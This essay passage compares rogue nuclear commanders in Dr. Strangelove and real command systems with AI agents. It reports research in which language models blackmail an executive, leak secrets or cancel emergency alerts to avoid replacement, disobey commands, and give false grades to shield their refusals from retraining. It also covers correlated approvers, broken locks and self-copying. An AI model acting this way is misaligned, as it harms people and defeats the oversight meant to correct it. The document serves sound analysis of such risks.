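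The courts have split over the government's designations of Anthropic. In August a federal judge in California set one aside, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record as "slim". On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold another, made under a broader law, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority assumed that Anthropic's intentions were noble but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". It thought the lack of a kill switch did not settle the matter, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version.

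Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law targeted sabotage and deceit, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. Two of the judges also distrusted the model itself. At the hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) lists the case as ongoing in November.

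Henderson's distinction is a good reason not to call Anthropic a rogue, because a supplier that announces its limits lets the customer go elsewhere. She warned, though, that the next supplier would face the same demand. Even an honest supplier can leave a commander without working software. A company's veto isn't a neutral safeguard, since Amodei himself includes AI companies among those that might misuse AI to gain power.

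The Pentagon's rule has a different weakness. Kong believed that Ripper's order was lawful, and a crew that accepts every apparently lawful order would have flown to the same target. To learn that Washington was safe, Kong needed a report from someone other than Ripper, which neither a list of forbidden uses nor a promise to stay within the law would have given him.

### A machine instead of an officer

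Automation seems to remove the choice between trusting several officers, any of whom might go rogue, and relying on one leader, whom an enemy might kill. A government can put machines in several places, and none of them will come to believe, as Ripper does, that fluoridation is a Communist plot. But a machine may accidentally start a war that no human wants.

Automation may appeal most to governments that fear their own officers. Johnson suggests that an authoritarian regime worried about a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that only a small circle of trusted officials was involved. He also thinks more automation could make unauthorized use less likely, although he expects AI in strategic decisions to be destabilizing overall.

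In the film, Ripper's machine counterpart is the Soviet Doomsday Machine, which sets off buried bombs if a nuclear attack hits the country or if anyone tries to disarm it. Dr. Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser, explains that the machine is frightening because it rules out "human meddling". It is authorized in advance, it alone determines whether the trigger has occurred, and no one can recall it. Unlike Ripper, it doesn't need to cut off communications or rely on an obedient crew. A rogue Soviet commander couldn't misuse it, but it makes Ripper's attack fatal to everyone.

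The Doomsday Machine also fails as a deterrent, because the Soviet premier was saving the announcement for the following Monday. Johnson finds a similar problem in real automation, which a state would struggle to demonstrate to an enemy before a crisis. He compares this to a driver in a game of chicken who tears out the steering wheel but can't throw it out of the window, so the other driver doesn't know he has given up control.

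The real Soviet system, Perimeter, was probably less automatic. Some accounts describe a machine that would have fired by itself on detecting an attack, but say Moscow never activated it. But the journalist David Hoffman writes in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Soviet leaders would have switched the system on in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command, a few duty officers in a deep bunker would have decided whether to launch.

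Johnson notes that in 2011 the head of Russia's missile forces said Perimeter exists and is operational, but its characteristics remain unknown. If "operational" means only that crews keep it ready to be activated, as it may, the accounts conflict less than they seem to. If Hoffman is right, Perimeter had more in common with Plan R than with the Doomsday Machine. It would have given a few officers the authority to destroy another country when they lost contact with their superiors, and they would have had to rely almost entirely on its sensors to learn why contact was lost.

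A government could use AI more modestly, to watch its officers. Lin proposes this for the Personnel Reliability Program, under which the Pentagon continuously evaluates people who work with nuclear weapons. An AI could search incoming records for signs of trouble, such as debts or heavy drinking, and pass what it finds to a human reviewer.

The reviewer would have a hard job. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten people out of 10,000 would misuse their access, and that the system flags nine of them along with 1 percent of everyone else. The reviewer would get about 109 names, of which about 100 would belong to harmless people. The system could still be useful, since the reviewer would have about 109 files to read instead of 10,000.

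### When nobody goes rogue

Passive loss of control, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as a series of "small, apparently sensible decisions", fits the story badly. In their scenario, a company lets AI write its emails and then manage its projects, and competitors have to do the same or fall behind. Soon the work moves too fast for people to supervise, so the company needs more AI. Armies face the same pressure, because a force without AI would lose to one that had it. Eventually people can't switch the systems off without wrecking the economy, and they no longer have the skills to run it themselves.

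The last step is open to doubt. Modern societies can't switch off their power grids either, yet engineers still control them. Dependence becomes loss of control only if people can no longer tell what the systems are doing or change it. Competition doesn't necessarily lead to that, since a company that can't correct its AI's mistakes may lose money to one that can.

This process keeps two of Ripper's five conditions, the delegated authority and, by the end, the lack of any recall. Nobody lies about an attack or cuts the telephone lines, and nobody has to obey a madman. The repairs to Plan R don't help much, because there is no single order for a second officer to question. The closest parallel in the film is Muffley's approval of the plan, some time before the story begins.

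## Does the comparison hold for AI systems?

An AI system would repeat Ripper's offense only if people gave it power and it used that power against their will. A system that recommends a nuclear strike when asked for advice may be dangerous, but it hasn't disobeyed anyone. Researchers have studied both kinds of behavior in simulations with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

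### An agent without permission

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Deployed*, came closest to testing Ripper's offense. They had language models act as autonomous agents in high-stakes scenarios involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. Developers train models to be helpful, harmless and honest, but the scenarios set these aims against each other, so that an agent might serve its mission best by doing something catastrophic or by lying. In 14,400 simulations with 12 models, some agents did such things although nobody had pushed them to. Models that reasoned better were often more dangerous.

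In the main simulations the agent had the authority to act, so a catastrophic choice was terrible judgment rather than mutiny. The researchers also found that agents without that authority could violate both their instructions and a superior's commands. They tested withdrawn authority only on OpenAI's GPT-4o, running each scenario 1,000 times, and counted at most eight violations under any condition.

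That is a rate of 0.8 percent at worst, so GPT-4o nearly always stayed within the limit. But software may face the same kind of decision many times. At that rate, a system that faced it 100 times would have about a 55 percent chance (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰) of disobeying at least once. This result is weak evidence about the other eleven models, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

### Models as insider threats

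Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reported much higher rates in 2025 experiments that treated 16 models from several developers as possible insider threats. Each model played "Alex", an agent that read all of a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. In the main version, Alex had instructions to serve American interests. It then learned from the emails that the company was changing direction and would replace it that day with a model with the opposite goals, and that the executive in charge of the change was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 percent, and GPT-4o in 15 percent. Llama 4 Maverick never did.

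When Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, none of the models attempted blackmail, but many did when either was present alone. With only a conflict over goals, every model leaked confidential documents to a supposed competitor that shared the model's goal, at rates from 4 to 100 percent. Nothing proved that the competitor's email was genuine, so part of the failure was treating a false message as genuine, as Kong's crew did.

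The version most like Plan R was also the least realistic, and Anthropic calls it "extremely contrived". The model was allowed to cancel automatic emergency alerts only if it was certain that they were false. The executive who planned to replace it was then trapped in a room without enough oxygen. Like Ripper, the model had authority that depended on a condition, and nobody else checked whether the condition held. Five of the ten models in the published results canceled the alert in more than 80 percent of runs, leaving him to die.

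Direct orders helped only partly. When Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage and not to disclose confidential information, the rate of blackmail fell from 96 to 37 percent and the rate of leaking fell from 96 to 75 percent.

These rates come from scenarios that Anthropic rewrote repeatedly until its own models misbehaved. It also removed honest options, for example by making the rest of the board unreachable. Kubrick's advisers couldn't find a way to start their war without a madman, and Anthropic's researchers found it almost as hard to get their models to misbehave. The experiments don't measure how often a real system would end up in such a situation.

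The artificial setting may also have made the models look better than they are. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was being tested, the model attempted blackmail in 6.5 percent of the runs where it said it was in a test and 55 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real. Anthropic treats this result cautiously because a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what produced its behavior.

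According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, a longer account of the same work, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the original failure to safety training that consisted mostly of conversations, with almost no examples of an agent using tools. In that unfamiliar role, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction about AI often does. Part of the remedy was training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, which cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent in one experiment.

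AI models can still disobey in other ways. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put twelve newer models into a simulated AI laboratory where a manager had overruled the model's objections to an experiment. Most of the models sometimes interfered anyway, but they usually told the team. Ten of the twelve never interfered secretly in a combined 200 runs. The researchers were searching for failures and ran each model only 20 times, so the results can't be used to rank the models. Telling people makes a model different from Ripper if it does so while they can still intervene, since Ripper told his superiors only once they couldn't call the bombers back.

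### Presidents and advisers

Two 2026 studies of nuclear crises seem to conflict on how readily models use nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model announced its intentions and separately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The models bluffed freely. They sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none made a concession or withdrew, even when it was losing badly.

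Accounts of the games differ on how often the models used nuclear weapons. Payne wrote that they used battlefield nuclear weapons in "almost all games," according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, a summary from his university, King's College London, describes such use as "less common" than threats. Both can be true, since every game included nuclear signaling. Full-scale nuclear war was rare by both accounts.

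In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found far more restraint. They asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 expert-written scenarios, varying the country and the wording, and repeated every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini recommended actual use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

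The answers were unstable, with all five runs agreeing on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, which might reflect sound strategic analysis or a stereotype.

The studies' results probably differ because they set different tasks. Payne's models played to win against an opponent that might deceive them, sometimes under a deadline, while Jensen and colleagues asked for a single piece of advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) shows how much the task matters. It presented the decision as the last move of a board game in which a nuclear launch guaranteed victory and the opponent couldn't retaliate. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 percent of runs in every version. In the benchmark, none of the eight models, including GPT-5.2, chose nuclear use more than 1.9 percent of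 the time.

Touchent also found that the language a model reasoned in could change its decision. Claude Sonnet 4.6, playing a country already certain to win, launched in 93 percent of runs when he told it to reason in English and in 37 percent when he told it to reason in Japanese. The description of the game was the same English text in both cases.

These are good reasons to worry about a leader who relies on a model's advice, but none of the models acted without authority, as Ripper did. Payne's models played the president, and the others advised a government. In the film, Muffley could have taken Turgidson's advice and ordered an all-out attack without exceeding his authority. The closest parallel to Ripper in Payne's games is a rule that occasionally replaces a player's move, at random, with a more aggressive one to represent an accident or an unauthorized act. Only that player knows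 that the move was unintended.

### How much the experiments prove

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to active loss of control, such as deception and self-preservation. The reviewers asked whether each study measured what it was meant to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory. They concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence rather than the probability of the event.

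No study scored highly on whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory. Even for deception, which had the most evidence, the reviewers couldn't tell whether models were pursuing a goal or reproducing patterns triggered by an artificial prompt. Better experiments may not fully solve this, because a realistic test of the most dangerous behavior could be too risky to run.

The review covers models only up to mid-2025 and leaves out passive loss of control, such as people gradually handing over decisions. It may also overrepresent striking results, since the reviewers chose studies partly for their influence.

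An experiment can refute the claim that a model would never turn on its operator, and Anthropic's did so for most of the models it tested. But it can't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. Historians of nuclear command, by contrast, have decades of real service to study but can't rerun a crisis. In 2025 Anthropic knew of no case of a model turning on its operator outside simulations, but a small one has since occurred. Lynch and colleagues recount that a volunteer who maintained a software library rejected code from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

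### Screening a model

In principle, screening carries over to AI better than any other nuclear safeguard. The United States had only about 112 commander-years of predelegation, too few to show that a rogue order was very unlikely, but a developer can put a model through hundreds of thousands of simulated crises. By the rule of thumb applied earlier to the commanders, 300,000 runs without a failure would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a failure rate above one in 100,000. Jensen and colleagues collected more than 300,000 answers. Testers can also monitor a model more closely than any general would tolerate, by reading its stated reasoning and recording everything it does.

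The guarantee covers only situations like those in the test, and only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) compares a misaligned agent to an employee who has sincerely absorbed a slightly wrong version of the company's goals. It argues that no test before deployment can detect such an agent, but this follows from defining the agent as one that behaves correctly in every test. Real models may be less consistent, and Anthropic's tests did catch Claude Opus 4 misbehaving.

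Training can also make a test unreliable. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But according to Kutasov and colleagues, it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Similarly, a psychiatrist's questions would be a poor test of an officer who had memorized the right answers.

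A model's motives are harder to judge than an officer's. Eisenhower and his advisers could guess what might tempt a commander whose carrier had just been torpedoed. Anthropic couldn't say whether its models blackmailed people out of something like self-preservation, through faulty reasoning about the company's interests, or because the setup looked suspicious. Experience with people also doesn't prepare anyone for an adviser that usually launches when it reasons in English and usually doesn't in Japanese.

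### When the second approver is a copy

The two-person rule loses the most in the move from officers to machines. The one-in-a-million chance that two officers both go rogue depends on their failures being independent. More generally, suppose that each of two approvers fails with probability *p*, and that the correlation between their failures is *r*. The probability that both fail is

*p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*)

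The first term is the probability that two unrelated failures coincide, and the second is what shared causes add. If *r* is 1, the sum is simply *p*, so the second approver is useless. With *p* at 0.1 percent, as for the officers, the results are:

| Correlation between failures (*r*) | Probability that both fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million |
| 0.01 | about 11 in a million |
| 0.1 | about 100 in a million |
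| 0.5 | about 500 in a million |
| 1 | 1,000 in a million, or one in a thousand |

A correlation of only 0.01 makes a double failure eleven times as likely as it would be if the failures were independent. If an honest officer goes along with a rogue commander one time in ten, the correlation is about 0.1.

Two copies of one model could be much worse. They have the same training and therefore the same flaws, and if they also receive the same false report, their correlation could approach 1. Random variation would lower it somewhat, since a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question. But an approver that disagrees at random will also block some proper orders, which fails the "always" half of the always/never dilemma.

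Models from different developers should be more independent, but a bad enough situation can still make both misbehave. In Anthropic's main scenario, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 percent of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80 percent, so even if their results were independent, both would have attempted it about 77 percent of the time. A real approver would have a different job, however, and nobody would be threatening to replace it. In Anthropic's control runs, where the models had no such motive, they almost never misbehaved.

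Models loyal to the same principle could also fail together. Lynch and colleagues asked models to grade transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. Several Claude models often gave false grades when an honest grade would have helped to train that refusal away. Models from other developers did this much less often. The researchers had picked refusals that Claude models were likely to care about, so the gap may reflect those cases more than Claude in general. Still, it suggests that a second approver from the same family might side with the first.

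A human approver shares fewer of a model's flaws but needs information that doesn't come from the model. Researchers are also studying how people can supervise models they don't trust.

### Locks and recall

A permissive action link works partly because a bomb can't look for the code, whereas an AI agent might look for a way around its lock. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The tests were run with safeguards off and no active defenders, and the models had some accidental extra access. An agent with such skills might acquire power that nobody had delegated to it. The rogue-commander comparison wouldn't cover that case, because a commander with predelegated authority could misuse only what his government had given him.

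Locks are still worth having because instructions alone don't prevent an action. Blackmail continued after Anthropic had forbidden it, but an agent with no way to send email could not have sent a threat. Xu and colleagues propose isolating agents and requiring human approval for dangerous actions. These safeguards can fail even if the AI does nothing to evade them. The Air Force reportedly set its lock code to eight zeros, and a person who approves every request within seconds provides about as much protection as that code did.

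AI systems also need guarding in far more places than nuclear weapons do. Participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) described AI's risks as less certain than those of nuclear weapons and more widely spread across military and civilian life. The Pentagon knows where its warheads are, but it can't keep a similar inventory of every office that lets an AI agent send email or change software.

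Recall could work better for AI than it did for SAC. A developer that controls the computers can stop a model, restore an earlier version and correct a flaw in every copy at once, while an air force would have to retrain or replace its officers one at a time. That advantage disappears if the model has copied itself elsewhere. Uuk and colleagues found only two studies of whether models can do this, and their findings conflicted.

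Switching off an AI agent also doesn't undo what it has already done, such as launching a missile or publishing a secret, just as Ripper's death didn't recall the bombers.
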